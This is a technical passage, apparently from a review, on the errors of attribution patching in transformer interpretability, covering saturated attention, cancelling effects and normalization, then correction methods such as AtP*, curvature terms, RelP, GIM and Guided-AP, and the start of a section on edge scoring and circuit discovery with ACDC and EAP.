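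The study also estimated $L_3$ by measuring curvature at the start, middle and end of each patch. In GPT-2, the median estimate fell from 0.065 for heads in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last, which makes sense because an early head has more of the network after it. Gemma 2 2B showed no such trend. The resulting bounds held for 82% of head-prompt pairs in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma. The bounds can fail because three measurements may miss a sharper change between them.

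### Saturated attention

Suppose a head attends to only two tokens, and the first token's attention score exceeds the second's by $d$. The softmax then gives the first token a weight of

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}.$$

At $d = 6$ the weight is 0.998. If patching the query moves $d$ to −2, the weight drops to 0.119, a change of −0.88. The slope at the starting point is $w(1-w) \approx 0.0025$. Multiplying it by the change in $d$, −8, gives an estimate of −0.02, which is about 45 times too small.

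| Start and end of $d$ | True change in weight | Gradient estimate | With the quadratic term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to −2 | −0.88 | −0.02 | −0.10 |
| −2 to 6 | +0.88 | +0.84 | +3.40 |
| 0 to −8 | −0.50 | −2.00 | −2.00 |

The quadratic term hardly helps in the first row, because the curve is also nearly straight at $d = 6$ and the steep part lies further along. In the second row, the gradient estimate happens to be almost right, and adding the quadratic term makes it much worse. In the third row, the patch moves into a flat region instead of out of one, and the gradient predicts a weight of −1.5, which is impossible.

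In a screening search, the first row is the most harmful, because an important query or key gets a score near zero.

Saturation seems to explain most of the queries and keys that attribution patching ranked far too low in Pythia 12B. Kramár and colleagues found that, for many of them, patching substantially changed an attention weight. When they recomputed the attention weights exactly and used the gradient only for the rest of the network, most of these false negatives disappeared. This is good evidence that the softmax caused them, because the approximation of everything after it stayed the same.

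Activation functions in MLPs have flat regions too. Scoring a neuron by its output avoids the neuron's own activation function, but the effect of a connection into the neuron still has to pass through that function.

### Direct and indirect effects that cancel

A component can raise the metric directly and lower it through later layers. Suppose its direct effect is 1.0 and its indirect effect is −0.8, for a total of 0.2. If the gradient gets the direct part right but overstates the indirect part by 25%, it predicts $1.0 - 1.0 = 0$, and the component drops out of the ranking. If it understates the indirect part by 25%, it predicts $1.0 - 0.6 = 0.4$, twice the true effect.

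Both estimates are off by 0.2, which is small compared with either part. Cancellation adds no error of its own, but it shrinks the total that we compare the error with. If $\varepsilon$ is the relative error in the indirect part, the relative error in the total is

$$\varepsilon \times \frac{|I_{\text{indirect}}|}{|I_{\text{total}}|},$$

or $4\varepsilon$ in this example. Self-repair often produces such opposing effects, because later layers then offset part of what a component contributes.

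Kramár and colleagues looked for cancellation by dividing each neuron's direct effect by its total effect, ignoring signs. The ratio is 5 in the example above. In Pythia 12B, the median was 0.77 among neurons that had any direct effect. They then examined three neurons that plain attribution patching had ranked far too low, but that ranked much better when they blocked the gradient through one layer at a time. Two of these had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2. If a neuron's direct and total effects have the same sign, overstating the indirect effect by 23% would reduce the first neuron's score to zero, and 9% would do the same for the second.

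The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between different indirect routes. Three neurons are weak evidence, but the mechanism is plausible. Cancellation also seems to matter less when researchers average over many prompts, because the balance between the two parts varies between prompt pairs.

### Products that count the same change twice

Attention scores are products of queries and keys, which both come from the residual stream. Edin and colleagues use a scalar example to illustrate the problem this causes. Suppose $X = 3$, the query is $4X = 12$ and the key is $5X = 15$, so the attention score is $12 \times 15 = 180$. Setting $X$ to zero lowers the score by 180. By the product rule, the gradient is $4 \times 15 + 5 \times 12 = 120$, and multiplying it by 3 gives an estimated drop of 360, twice the actual drop.

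The gradient counts the loss of the product twice, once through the query with the key held at 15, and once through the key with the query held at 12. The score is $20X^2$, so its second derivative is 40, and the quadratic term in the expansion above is $\tfrac12 \times 40 \times 9 = 180$ for $\delta = -3$. Adding this to the gradient's estimate of −360 gives the true change of −180. There is no remainder because the third derivative of a quadratic is zero.

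The linear estimate is exactly twice the true drop only if the patch removes all of $X$. If a component supplies only 1 of the 3 units, removing it takes the score from 180 to 80. The true drop is 100 and the estimate is 120, which is 20% too high. The estimate has no such error for a component that affects the query but not the key, because the product is then linear in what the component supplies. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that their remedy, which halves the gradient, is too coarse for this reason.

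The same thing can happen wherever a network multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. For example, attention multiplies values by attention weights, and many newer models use MLPs that multiply two functions of the residual stream.

### Replacing or rescaling the residual stream

Normalization is nearly harmless for small patches and very harmful for large ones. Kramár and colleagues analyse a toy model that does nothing except divide a vector by its length:

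$$\mathcal{M}(n) = \frac{n}{\|n\|}.$$

Dividing the vector by its length cancels a small change along the vector but preserves a small change at right angles to it, which barely affects the length.

Now suppose the clean stream is $(1, 0)$ and patching replaces it with $(0, 1)$. The true output becomes $(0, 1)$, but the gradient estimate is $(1, 1)$, which adds the new content without removing the old. If the metric is the first coordinate, the true effect is −1 and the estimated effect is 0.

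If the replacement has the same length as the original but lies at an angle $\theta$ to it, the prediction is off by $1 - \cos\theta$. The error divided by the true change is $\sin(\theta/2)$, which is 9% at 10°, 50% at 60° and 71% at 90°. The angle is usually small when one head is patched, but it can be large when the whole residual stream is patched.

If the stream goes straight into normalization, doubling it leaves the output unchanged, as the gradient correctly predicts. But the gradient also predicts no change when the patch reverses the stream's sign, which turns an output of $(1, 0)$ into $(-1, 0)$.

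In the middle of a network, even doubling the stream changes the result, because later layers add their outputs to a larger stream. Suppose the stream is $(1, 0)$ and a later layer adds $(0, 1)$. After the final normalization, the second coordinate is $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$. If we triple the stream, the later layer still adds $(0, 1)$ because it reads a normalized copy, but the final normalization divides by a larger norm, so the second coordinate drops to $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$. The true change is −0.39, but the gradient predicts −0.71, which would reduce the coordinate to zero.

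Normalization was enough to make estimates for the residual stream near the final layer inaccurate. Nanda had expected these estimates to be almost perfect, because hardly anything nonlinear remains after that point.

### Curvature at the component and further downstream

According to *When Attribution Patching Lies*, most of the error comes from the network after the patched component, and earlier remedies fell short because they dealt only with the nonlinearity at the component. The main evidence comes from MLP neurons, patched at the input $z$ to their activation function $f$. Across three model families, the curvature of the metric with respect to $z$ was 2 to 66 times the curvature of $f$, and the two curvatures had a correlation of 0.04. Correcting the estimates with $\tfrac12 f''(z)\delta^2$ produced errors above 750%, which were larger than the errors without the correction.

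These numbers are striking, but they don't establish the claim. If $a = f(z)$ is the neuron's output, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2M}{dz^2} = \frac{dM}{da}\,f''(z) + \frac{d^2M}{da^2}\,f'(z)^2.$$

The first term on the right is the curvature of the activation function, multiplied by the slope of everything after it. The second is the curvature of the downstream network. The comparison used $f''(z)$ alone and left out the slope $dM/da$, which varies in size and sign between neurons. So even if the downstream network were linear, $f''(z)$ could be almost uncorrelated with the true curvature.

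The 750% figure is also hard to reconcile with the 2- to 66-fold gap. If the curvature of $f$ were much smaller than the other, using it would make the correction too weak and leave the error roughly unchanged. An error above 750% suggests that the correction was far too strong, as one would expect from omitting a small slope.

In the study, errors were also far larger for neurons scored before the activation function $f$ than after it, although the true effect and the downstream network are the same in both cases. Most of the error for neurons scored before $f$ must therefore have come from $f$ itself.

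For attention heads, the claim about downstream curvature is true almost by definition. The study patched each head's output after the head's own softmax and before a linear projection into the residual stream, so all of the error has to arise after that projection.

These findings conflict less with those of Kramár and colleagues than they seem to, because both groups could be right about the components they tested. The false negatives Kramár and colleagues found were mostly queries and keys, which feed directly into a softmax, and correcting the approximation at that softmax helped. The same softmax is also downstream of every head in earlier layers, so whether its curvature counts as "local" depends on where the patch is applied.

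*When Attribution Patching Lies* directly compares Kramár and colleagues' method with adding the quadratic term, on Pythia 410M. Their method lowered the median error for heads from 4.4% to 2.9%, while adding the quadratic term lowered it to 1.0%. However, the comparison used a reimplementation of their method, and the paper's description of the layer-by-layer step differs from the original. More importantly, it scored the outputs of heads, where the repair to queries and keys can help little. The result is therefore not evidence against repairing the softmax when scoring queries and keys.

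### Several components changed at once

A perfect score for every component would still not predict what happens when several of them change together. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* writes the metric as a function $F(t)$, where $t_i$ runs from 0, for component $i$'s clean activation, to 1, for its full patch. For two components, the expansion up to second order is

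$$F(1,1) - F(0,0) \approx g_1 + g_2 + \tfrac12 H_{11} + \tfrac12 H_{22} + H_{12},$$

where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the attribution patching scores and each $H_{ij}$ is a second derivative of $F$. The diagonal terms $H_{11}$ and $H_{22}$ belong to one component each, and a better estimate for a single component can include them. The off-diagonal term $H_{12}$ belongs to the pair.

The AND and OR gates used earlier have only this last kind of curvature. When both inputs of the AND gate are on, the two scores are correct and add up to −2, but removing both inputs lowers the output by only 1 because $H_{12} = 1$. In the OR gate, both scores are correctly 0, but removing both inputs lowers the output by 1 because $H_{12} = -1$.

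The query-key example can also involve an interaction between components. Suppose one component supplies the whole query of 12 and another supplies the whole key of 15. Removing either one, or both, lowers the attention score by 180. The individual estimates are now exact, but they add up to 360, which is 180 more than the effect of removing both. When a single variable supplied both the query and the key, the same excess of 180 was an approximation error.

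In Nanda's example from the name task, a name mover head can attend to the right name only if its query carries information about which name occurs twice and its keys carry information about where each name is. If the two prompts contain the same names in the same places, the keys already match and patching the query is enough. If the prompts contain different names, patching either the query or the keys alone can fail. Real activation patching also misses this interaction unless the experimenter patches both, so Nanda usually takes such cases as a sign that the prompt pair needs improving.

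Measuring all pairwise terms takes a lot of compute. *When Attribution Patching Lies* leaves them out, and says the number of curvature computations would grow with the square of the number of components. But in principle, one computation per component should be enough, because differentiating a component's score with respect to all the other shifts gives its interactions with all of them. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so 144 computations would cover all 10,296 pairs.

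Pairwise terms are not always enough either. If three components can each do the same job alone, removing all three destroys the behaviour, but every individual score and every pairwise term is zero. The loss appears only in the third-order term.

Interactions also affect methods that use real interventions on groups of components. Kramár and colleagues analyse their random-subset method assuming that components interact only in pairs. If each component has a probability $p$ of being in a subset, the method's estimate of a component's effect averages its individual effect plus $p$ times the sum of its interactions with all the others. They set $p$ to 1% or 3%, which keeps this bias small unless the interactions add up to many times the individual effect.

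### Approximation error and different meanings of importance

A gradient score may disagree with an experiment because the gradient is a poor approximation, or because the score and the experiment measure different things. Taking more steps along the path can help tell these cases apart. If the path changes only one head, any error due to linearity should shrink as the number of steps grows.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* ran this calculation for nine combinations of model and task. For five of these combinations, the table gives the error on the five most important heads.

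| Model and task | One gradient | Ten steps along the path |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, name task | 18.1% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, name task | 14.8% | 3.2% |
| Pythia 410M, name task | 22.3% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B, factual completion | 51.7% | 40.6% |
| Pythia 410M, factual completion | 68.7% | 63.9% |

Taking more steps removed most of the error in the first two rows, so that error was due to linearity, but most of the error in the last three rows remained. For Pythia 410M on the name task, the error was still 18.5% with 35 steps, and a different multi-step method also levelled off near 18%. The metric may change too sharply for 35 steps to capture. More likely, the estimated and measured effects in this study differ in something besides linearity, such as how the study computed or averaged them. Either way, the very large errors on factual completion are weak evidence about the linear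 approximation itself.

Edin and colleagues designed their modified gradient to estimate the effect of changing several interacting attention scores together, rather than of changing each one alone. On the name task in GPT-2 small, it estimates the effects of patching single heads much less accurately than plain attribution patching, with an error of 54.7% against 18.1% on the top five heads. However, its top-ranked connections reproduce the model's behaviour much better, with a benchmark score of 2.24 against 1.20. These results are consistent because a head that shares a function with another can have a small individual effect and still belong in the circuit.

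Attention self-repair also produces zero gradients. Unlike those in saturated attention, these involve no approximation error, because changing one of the scores alone has no effect.

An inaccurate estimate can be useful. When backup heads make up for the loss of a name mover, the full patch may have almost no effect, even though a partial patch changes the metric. The gradient can then give the name mover a high score. This score is a wrong estimate of the patching effect, but Nanda calls it "a feature not a bug" because it draws attention to a head that would not stand out in the exact measurement.

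## Ways to correct the estimates

Researchers improve attribution patching in four main ways. They replace part of the gradient with an exact calculation, add the curvature that a single gradient leaves out, change the rules for passing gradients backwards, or patch a few components and use the errors they find to adjust the other scores. Most of these methods are meant to estimate the effect of patching one component, but one of them, GIM, is meant to estimate the joint effect of changing several things at once.

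### Recomputing the attention weights

To find the queries and keys that saturated attention hides, AtP\*, the improved version of attribution patching by Kramár and colleagues, calculates the attention softmax exactly. To score a query, the analyst combines its value on the corrupted prompt with the keys from the clean prompt and works out the attention weights $w_{\text{patched}}$ that real patching would produce. The gradient then has to cover only what comes after the weights:

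$$\hat I(\text{query}) = \left(w_{\text{patched}} - w_{\text{clean}}\right)^{\top}\frac{\partial M}{\partial w}.$$

In the earlier two-token example, patching moved the score difference from 6 to −2, and the gradient estimated a change in weight of −0.02. Recomputing the weight gives the exact change, −0.88, but the rest of the network is still approximated linearly.

Keys are harder because one key affects the attention of every later position. A full softmax for every key and query would take work proportional to the cube of the prompt's length. However, patching a key changes only one attention score per query. If the token's weight is $w$ and its score changes by $\Delta$, the new weight is

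$$w' = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1-w}{w}\,e^{-\Delta}},$$

and the other weights keep their proportions to each other. For example, if the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the first score falls by 2, the new weights are 0.17, 0.62 and 0.21. With this shortcut, correcting all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

### Blocking one layer at a time

The other part of AtP\*, GradDrop, deals with direct and indirect effects that nearly cancel. It repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's $L$ layers, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream. If $\hat I_\ell(n)$ is the estimate with layer $\ell$ blocked, the final score is

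$$\hat c(n) = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left|\hat I_\ell(n)\right|.$$

The divisor is $L-1$ because blocking the component's own layer always gives zero.

In the earlier example of cancellation, a component with a true effect of 0.2 got a score of 0. Suppose the model has 12 layers and the indirect effect passes through only one of them. Blocking that layer leaves the direct effect of 1.0, and blocking any other layer gives 0, so GradDrop's score is 1/11, or 0.09. The component is no longer at the bottom of the ranking, but its score is a poor estimate of the effect's size and has no sign.

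GradDrop needs $L$ extra backward passes, though reusing intermediate results roughly halves the computation. Among attention components in Pythia 12B, GradDrop improved the estimates less than the softmax repair did. Kramár and colleagues recommend both repairs for a single prompt pair. Over many prompts, where cancellation matters less, they recommend only the softmax repair for attention and plain attribution patching for neurons.

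### A bound on missed components

Neither repair guarantees that a shortlist is complete. The random-subset check by Kramár and colleagues puts a limit on how large a missed effect could be. For a component outside the shortlist, let $D$ be the average effect of the subsets that contain it minus the average effect of those that don't, and let $s$ be the standard error of $D$. They test whether the component's true effect could be as large as some threshold $\theta$ with the statistic

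$$t = \frac{\theta - |D|}{s}.$$

A large $t$ makes an effect of size $\theta$ implausible. The bound is the smallest $\theta$ that the data rule out, at the chosen confidence level, for every component outside the shortlist. Testing many components does not weaken this guarantee, because the data must rule out a large effect for each of them.

For example, with 10,000 runs and a 1% chance of including each component, each component appears in about 100 subsets. If the subsets' effects have a standard deviation of 0.1, $s$ is about 0.01. A component with $D = 0.02$ then has an effect below about 0.044 with 99% confidence. Four times as many runs would halve the margin above $D$.

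Kramár and colleagues tried this test on Pythia 12B with the 1,024 highest-scoring components set aside. On a single prompt pair, it found the largest missed effect fairly early. On a set of prompt pairs, it took far fewer runs than verifying 1,024 components on every pair, because each random subset can use a different pair.

The test assumes that effects roughly add up and follow a normal distribution, and like verification it can miss dormant backups.

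### Adding the curvature

The largest term that attribution patching leaves out is usually $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$. Storing the whole Hessian $H$ would take far too much memory, but the correction needs only its product with $\delta$. *When Attribution Patching Lies* computes this Hessian-vector product with a second backward pass. The first pass computes the gradient $g$, and the second differentiates $g \cdot \delta$ to get $H\delta$. The correction is half the dot product of $\delta$ and $H\delta$. On Pythia 410M, this increased the time per prompt from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds.

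A large patch can go beyond the range where a quadratic curve fits. The multi-step version therefore divides the patch into $K$ equal parts, computes a new gradient and curvature at the start of each, and adds up the results:

$$\hat\Delta = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left[\nabla M(a_k)\cdot\frac{\delta}{K} + \frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^{\top}H(a_k)\,\delta\right], \qquad a_k = a + \frac{k}{K}\delta.$$

The bound on the remaining error falls with the square of $K$. In the saturated attention example, one step gives an estimated change of −0.10 and five steps give −0.92, while the true change is −0.88.

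The table shows the average error on the five most important heads. The last column is for integrated gradients with a separate path for each head.

| Model and task | One gradient | One curvature step | Five curvature steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, name task | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual completion | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | – |
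| GPT-2 small, name task | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-2 small, greater-than | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, factual completion | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Pythia 410M, name task | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |

On the name task in Llama, five steps removed 82% of the error. The patches in Pythia were too large for a single quadratic step, but several steps reduced the error to below its starting level. Neither method helps much with factual completion, where linearity is probably not the main problem.

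One curvature step lowered the top-five error for heads by 4% to 62% in 12 of the 14 combinations of model and task, although the paper's main text gives the range as 72% to 90%. Those figures match a different measure, the median error over all heads, most of which have little effect. This median fell by 72% for Pythia 410M and by 90% for Qwen2.5 1.5B. The step improved estimates for neurons scored by their output by only 2% to 7%, so plain attribution patching is enough for them.

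Five curvature steps and ten steps of integrated gradients both take ten backward passes per head. *When Attribution Patching Lies* compared the two across nine combinations and found no statistically reliable difference on seven and a small advantage for curvature on the other two. The paper also reports that curvature beat integrated gradients on the hardest case with less than a third of the compute. That claim compares five curvature steps, with an error of 18.0%, to 35 steps of integrated gradients, with an error of 18.5%. Ten steps of integrated gradients had a lower error than either, at 17.3%.

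### The cost of correcting every component

Whether the curvature correction saves compute depends on how many components share a backward pass. *When Attribution Patching Lies* attributes the method's low cost to a single Hessian-vector product that covers all components together, from which the analyst reads off each component's part. But if $\delta$ contains the changes to all components, the part belonging to component $i$ is

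$$\tfrac12\,\delta_i^{\top}H_{ii}\,\delta_i + \tfrac12\sum_{j\neq i}\delta_i^{\top}H_{ij}\,\delta_j.$$

Only the first term belongs in an estimate of the effect of patching $i$ alone. The second comes from interactions with other components. In the AND gate, where both inputs start at 1, removing one input changes the output by −1, which the gradient estimates correctly. The shared product adds ½, making the estimate −½.

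A separate calculation for each component avoids this mixing, but it takes one forward and two backward passes per component, whereas activation patching gives the exact effect with a single forward pass. It is unclear from the paper's figures which version it describes. The paper rules out ten-step integrated gradients for Llama 3.1 8B because a task would take about 25 days on one GPU. Yet it reports five-step curvature results for the same model, and by its own count these need the same number of backward passes per head. The error reductions are good evidence that curvature matters, but they don't establish that correcting for it takes less compute than patching.

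The analyst can get around the problem with random signs, multiplying each component's change by a random +1 or −1 before computing the shared product and applying the same sign again when reading off the component's part. The two signs cancel in the component's own term, leaving it unchanged, while the interaction terms change sign at random and average out over repetitions. In the AND gate, the extra ½ becomes +½ or −½ with equal probability. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* compares its own method with estimates of this kind.

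### The reliability score

*When Attribution Patching Lies* also uses the curvature term to identify untrustworthy estimates. Its reliability score is the size of the correction relative to the original estimate:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\top}H\delta|}{2\,|\nabla M\cdot\delta|}.$$

Despite the name, a high score means low reliability. Attribution patching badly underestimated head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small. The head has a score of 1.32, so the correction is larger than the estimate. Applying the correction raised the head's rank from 27th to 12th.

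The paper proposes scoring every component and correcting only those above a threshold. On the name task in GPT-2 small, a threshold of 0.1 achieved 97% of the full improvement with a reported 28% of the compute. The source of this saving is unclear, because the numerator of $\tilde R$ is twice the size of the correction, so calculating the score already gives the correction. The score could still save compute by showing where to use several steps or real patching.

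Used as a warning, it catches most bad estimates but also flags many good ones. In Pythia 410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large. Detection was much better in other tests that left out the quarter of components with the smallest patches or effects.

The score can also miss large errors. In the earlier attention example that starts from a score difference of 0, the gradient's estimate is four times too large, but $\tilde R$ is zero because the curvature at the starting point is zero.

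### Relevance patching

Relevance patching (RelP) replaces the gradient in the attribution patching formula with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, a 2015 method for tracing a network's output back to its input. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compute the coefficients in one backward pass with modified rules, so RelP needs two forward passes and one backward pass, the same as attribution patching.

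| Operation | Ordinary gradient | RelP rule |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization | Includes the change in the divisor | Treats the divisor as constant |
| Activation function $x\,g(x)$ | $g(x) + x\,g'(x)$ | $g(x)$ |
| Attention | Passes through values and attention weights | Passes through values only |
| Product of two inputs | Full gradient to each input | Half the gradient to each input |
| Linear layer | Multiplies by the weights | Same |

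The rule for activation functions can correct the sign of an estimate. GPT-2 uses the GELU function, a smooth version of the ReLU that dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. Suppose patching moves a neuron's input from −1 to 2, which raises its output by 2.11. The slope at −1 is −0.083, so the gradient predicts a fall of 0.25. The RelP coefficient at the same point is 0.159, which predicts a rise of 0.48. This has the right sign but is still far too small.

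In Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' tests on the name task, RelP correlated better with activation patching than plain attribution patching did in 23 of 24 comparisons. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 large, the correlation rose from 0.006 to 0.956, and for the residual stream in GPT-2 small, from 0.753 to 0.968. The exception was attention outputs in GPT-2 small, where it fell from 0.979 to 0.962. Correlations for Qwen2 7B remained modest, between 0.549 and 0.622.

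The paper lists the attention rule, but none of the experiments used it. This rule would also give every query and key a score of zero, because they affect the output only through the attention weights. The halving rule did not apply to GPT-2, which has no multiplicative gates. The improvement in GPT-2 large must therefore come from the rules for normalization and activation functions.

Freezing the normalization divisor can also make an estimate worse. In the toy model of Kramár and colleagues, which only divides a vector by its length, freezing gives the exact answer when patching replaces $(1, 0)$ with $(0, 1)$, because both vectors have the same length. But if patching only shortens the vector to $(0.9, 0)$, the true output does not change, as the ordinary gradient predicts, while the frozen version predicts a drop of 0.1. In general, freezing helps when the two vectors have similar lengths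 but point in very different directions, and tends to hurt when they are close together. This fits the large gains for the residual stream, where a patch replaces everything at a position.

These correlations don't show that RelP gets the sizes of effects right. Halving each product in a gated model, for example, could shrink the scores without lowering the correlation.

### Gradient Interaction Modifications

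Gradient Interaction Modifications, or GIM, combines frozen normalization and halved products with a change to the softmax. Edin and colleagues designed it to handle redundancy such as attention self-repair.

GIM recomputes the softmax at a temperature of 2 during the backward pass only, dividing the attention scores by 2 before exponentiating them. This spreads the weight more evenly, including to positions with different values. Take three positions with attention scores of 4, 4 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0. Setting the first score to 0 lowers the head's output by only 0.009, but setting both high scores to 0 lowers it by 0.32. The ordinary gradient predicts a drop of 0.02 for each score. At a temperature of 2, the prediction is 0.06 for each, or 0.12 for both. The prediction for both scores is now closer to the actual drop, but the prediction for one score is further from it.

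Halving also works better for some changes than for others. In the earlier example where an attention score equals $20X^2$, half the gradient estimate is exactly right when $X$ falls from 3 to 0. But when $X$ falls from 3 to 2, the score drops by 100. The gradient estimate is 120 and the halved estimate is 60, so halving makes the estimate worse. For a nonzero reduction $u$, the true drop is $40Xu - 20u^2$ and the halved estimate is $20Xu$. These are equal only when $u = X$, so the replacement value must be zero. For the change from 3 to 2, the curvature correction subtracts 20 from the gradient estimate of 120, which gives the correct drop of 100.

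Halving makes more sense as a way to share credit. When one component supplies the whole query and another supplies the whole key, each gets a halved score of 90. This is half of each component's individual effect of 180, but the two scores add up to the joint effect, which is also 180.

This difference in aims explains GIM's poor results in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, which measured the effect of patching one head at a time. GIM had a larger top-five error than plain gradients in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. For Llama 3.1 8B on factual completion, its five highest-scoring heads included 24% of the true top five, compared with 46% for plain gradients. But GIM lowered the median error over all heads in Pythia 410M from 4.4% to 2.6%, so its estimates can be more accurate for a typical head but less accurate for the most important ones. The earlier benchmark scores showed that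 GIM is good at finding connections that work together.

Edin and colleagues also tested which of GIM's three changes matter, using input words instead of internal components because this takes less compute. They measured how much a prediction weakened after removing the highest-scoring words. For Gemma 2 2B on a set of yes-or-no questions, GIM scored 0.59. It scored 0.53 without the temperature change, 0.37 without frozen normalization, and 0.09 without halving. In several other models, leaving out the temperature change made no difference or improved the result, so the most original part of GIM may be the least important, at least for input words.

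Nothing in GIM's scores shows when a patch changes only one attention score, in which case they overstate the effect.

### Learning from a few measured errors

Patching a component shows its actual effect, and therefore the error in its estimated effect. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (October 2026) uses these errors to adjust the estimates for unpatched components. Its method, Guided-AP, has one version for a single prompt and another for many prompts from the same task.

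On a single prompt, the method sorts the components by the size of their scores, divides them into equal groups, and patches a random sample from each. It then adds the sample's median error to every unmeasured score and uses the rest of the budget to patch the components with the largest scores. For example, if five unmeasured components have errors of −0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.04, adding a sample median of 0.03 to their scores reduces their total absolute error from 0.13 to 0.06. The method uses the median because no other constant gives a lower total absolute error on the sample.

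The sample uses up measurements that could have verified more large scores. The net gain in total error is

$$\text{gain} = H - E - C,$$

where $H$ is the improvement from the best possible shift, $E$ is what the method loses because the sample only approximates that shift, and $C$ is the error that the displaced measurements would have removed. Guided-AP therefore helps when most errors have the same sign and similar sizes. These conditions held well enough in Gemma 2 9B to give the 17% to 26% reduction in average error reported earlier. Adding one constant to all unmeasured scores does little to change their order, though, so this is mainly a way to improve effect sizes.

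To correct scores averaged over many prompts, the method measures each component's error on a few calibration prompts and adds the average error to that component's average score on the prompts under study. For attention heads on factual completion, this reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79% without any patching on those prompts. These reductions are relative to uncorrected scores, which is an easier comparison than the one used for the 17% to 26% figures.

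Using the average effects from the calibration prompts, without gradients, gave errors 6 to 15 times as large. Effects can vary greatly from prompt to prompt, and a few calibration prompts capture little of this variation. The gradient scores cover every prompt, so the calibration measurements only have to correct the errors in those scores.

Past errors can also help choose which components to patch on a new prompt. If a component's estimate is too high by 1 on half the prompts and too low by 1 on the other half, the best average correction is zero, yet the component is a strong candidate for patching. Guided-AP therefore predicts the size of the remaining error separately from its sign. The study projects that correcting averages saves more computation than it uses within a few thousand prompts, while the learned choice of components can take tens of thousands to do so.

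### Matching the method to the purpose

The best method for listing components to patch depends mostly on the type of component. Plain attribution patching works well for neurons scored by their output. Queries and keys need the recomputed softmax, which adds little compute. GradDrop is worth its extra backward passes mainly when there is only one prompt pair. RelP works better for whole MLP layers and the residual stream, when there are too many layers and positions to patch them all directly.

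Researchers who want to report effect sizes for a modest number of heads should patch each one directly. Patching every head in Llama 3.1 8B takes only 1,024 forward passes per prompt. With tens of thousands of neurons per layer, the single-prompt version of Guided-AP makes better use of a limited compute budget, and Guided-AP's corrected averages suit long studies of one task. Curvature is most useful for finding out why an estimate is wrong, since comparing one step with several shows whether the error comes from the size of the patch.

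GIM is the method to use for finding a set of components that work together, but papers should not report its scores as the effects of individual heads.

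## Scoring connections and assembling circuits

A component's score measures how much it matters, but not which later components use its output. On the Mary-and-John task, for example, Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that work mainly by changing the name movers' queries, which steers the name movers' attention away from the repeated name. A head that directly shifted the logits away from the repeated name could get the same score.

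Researchers score edges to tell such cases apart. Patching the edge from a sender $u$ to a receiver $v$ changes only the copy of $u$'s output that $v$ reads, while all other receivers still get the clean value. They usually aim to find a circuit, a small set of components and the edges between them that accounts for the behaviour.

### Why there are so many edges

Because layers only add to the residual stream, each component reads the sum of the token vectors and everything that earlier components wrote. Each component therefore has an edge to every later one, however many layers lie between them. An attention head reads the stream three times, for its query, key and value, and each reading has its own edge from every sender. A head in the last layer of GPT-2 small has 144 senders (the token vectors, 132 heads and 11 MLPs), so 432 edges lead into it.

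Of the 32,491 edges that Hanna and colleagues report for the model, 31,320 end at heads, 1,014 at MLPs and 157 at the logits. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. *EAP-GP* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports 2,235,025 edges for GPT-2 XL, which is 69 times as many edges for about 13 times as many parameters.

These counts include each edge once for the whole prompt. PEAP, a 2025 method that Barez and colleagues describe, also separates token positions, which makes the graph larger but shows how information moves between words.

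### ACDC

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated a search that researchers had been doing by hand. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), starts with the full graph $G$ and works backwards from the output. At each component, it replaces one incoming edge with its value from the corrupted prompt, runs the model, and measures how far the output has moved from the full model's. If $H$ is the graph that remains so far, ACDC permanently deletes edge $e$ when

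$$D(G\,\|\,H\setminus e) - D(G\,\|\,H) < \tau,$$

where $D$ is the KL divergence between the outputs and $\tau$ is a threshold that the analyst chooses. Deleted edges keep their corrupted values in all later tests. On the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier manual work had also found.

Like other searches that delete one thing at a time, ACDC may keep only one of two redundant edges, and which one it keeps depends on the order of the tests. Conmy and colleagues found that the order changed their results on one task. When they used the logit difference as the metric, ACDC missed the heads that work against the right answer, because deleting them raises the metric. KL divergence penalises a change in either direction, but ACDC still recovered those heads only at very small thresholds.

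ACDC's main drawback is the amount of compute it needs. It runs a forward pass for every edge it tests, or over two million passes per prompt for GPT-2 XL, and it must test edges in sequence because each test depends on earlier deletions. The number of passes grows with the number of edges, so roughly quadratically with the number of components, not exponentially as Syed and colleagues describe. This is still too fast for large models.

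### Edge attribution patching

Edge attribution patching, or EAP, estimates the effects of all edges at once. Nanda had outlined the idea, and Syed and colleagues turned it into a method for finding circuits. Let $z_u$ and $z'_u$ be the sender's clean and corrupted outputs. The receiver's input is the sum $x_v = \sum_u z_u$, so patching one edge changes $x_v$ by $z'_u - z_u$. To first order, the metric $M$ then falls by

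$$s(u \to v) = (z_u - z'_u)^{\top}\left.\frac{\partial M}{\partial x_v}\right|_{\text{clean}}.$$

With this choice of sign, a positive score means that the edge supports the behaviour.

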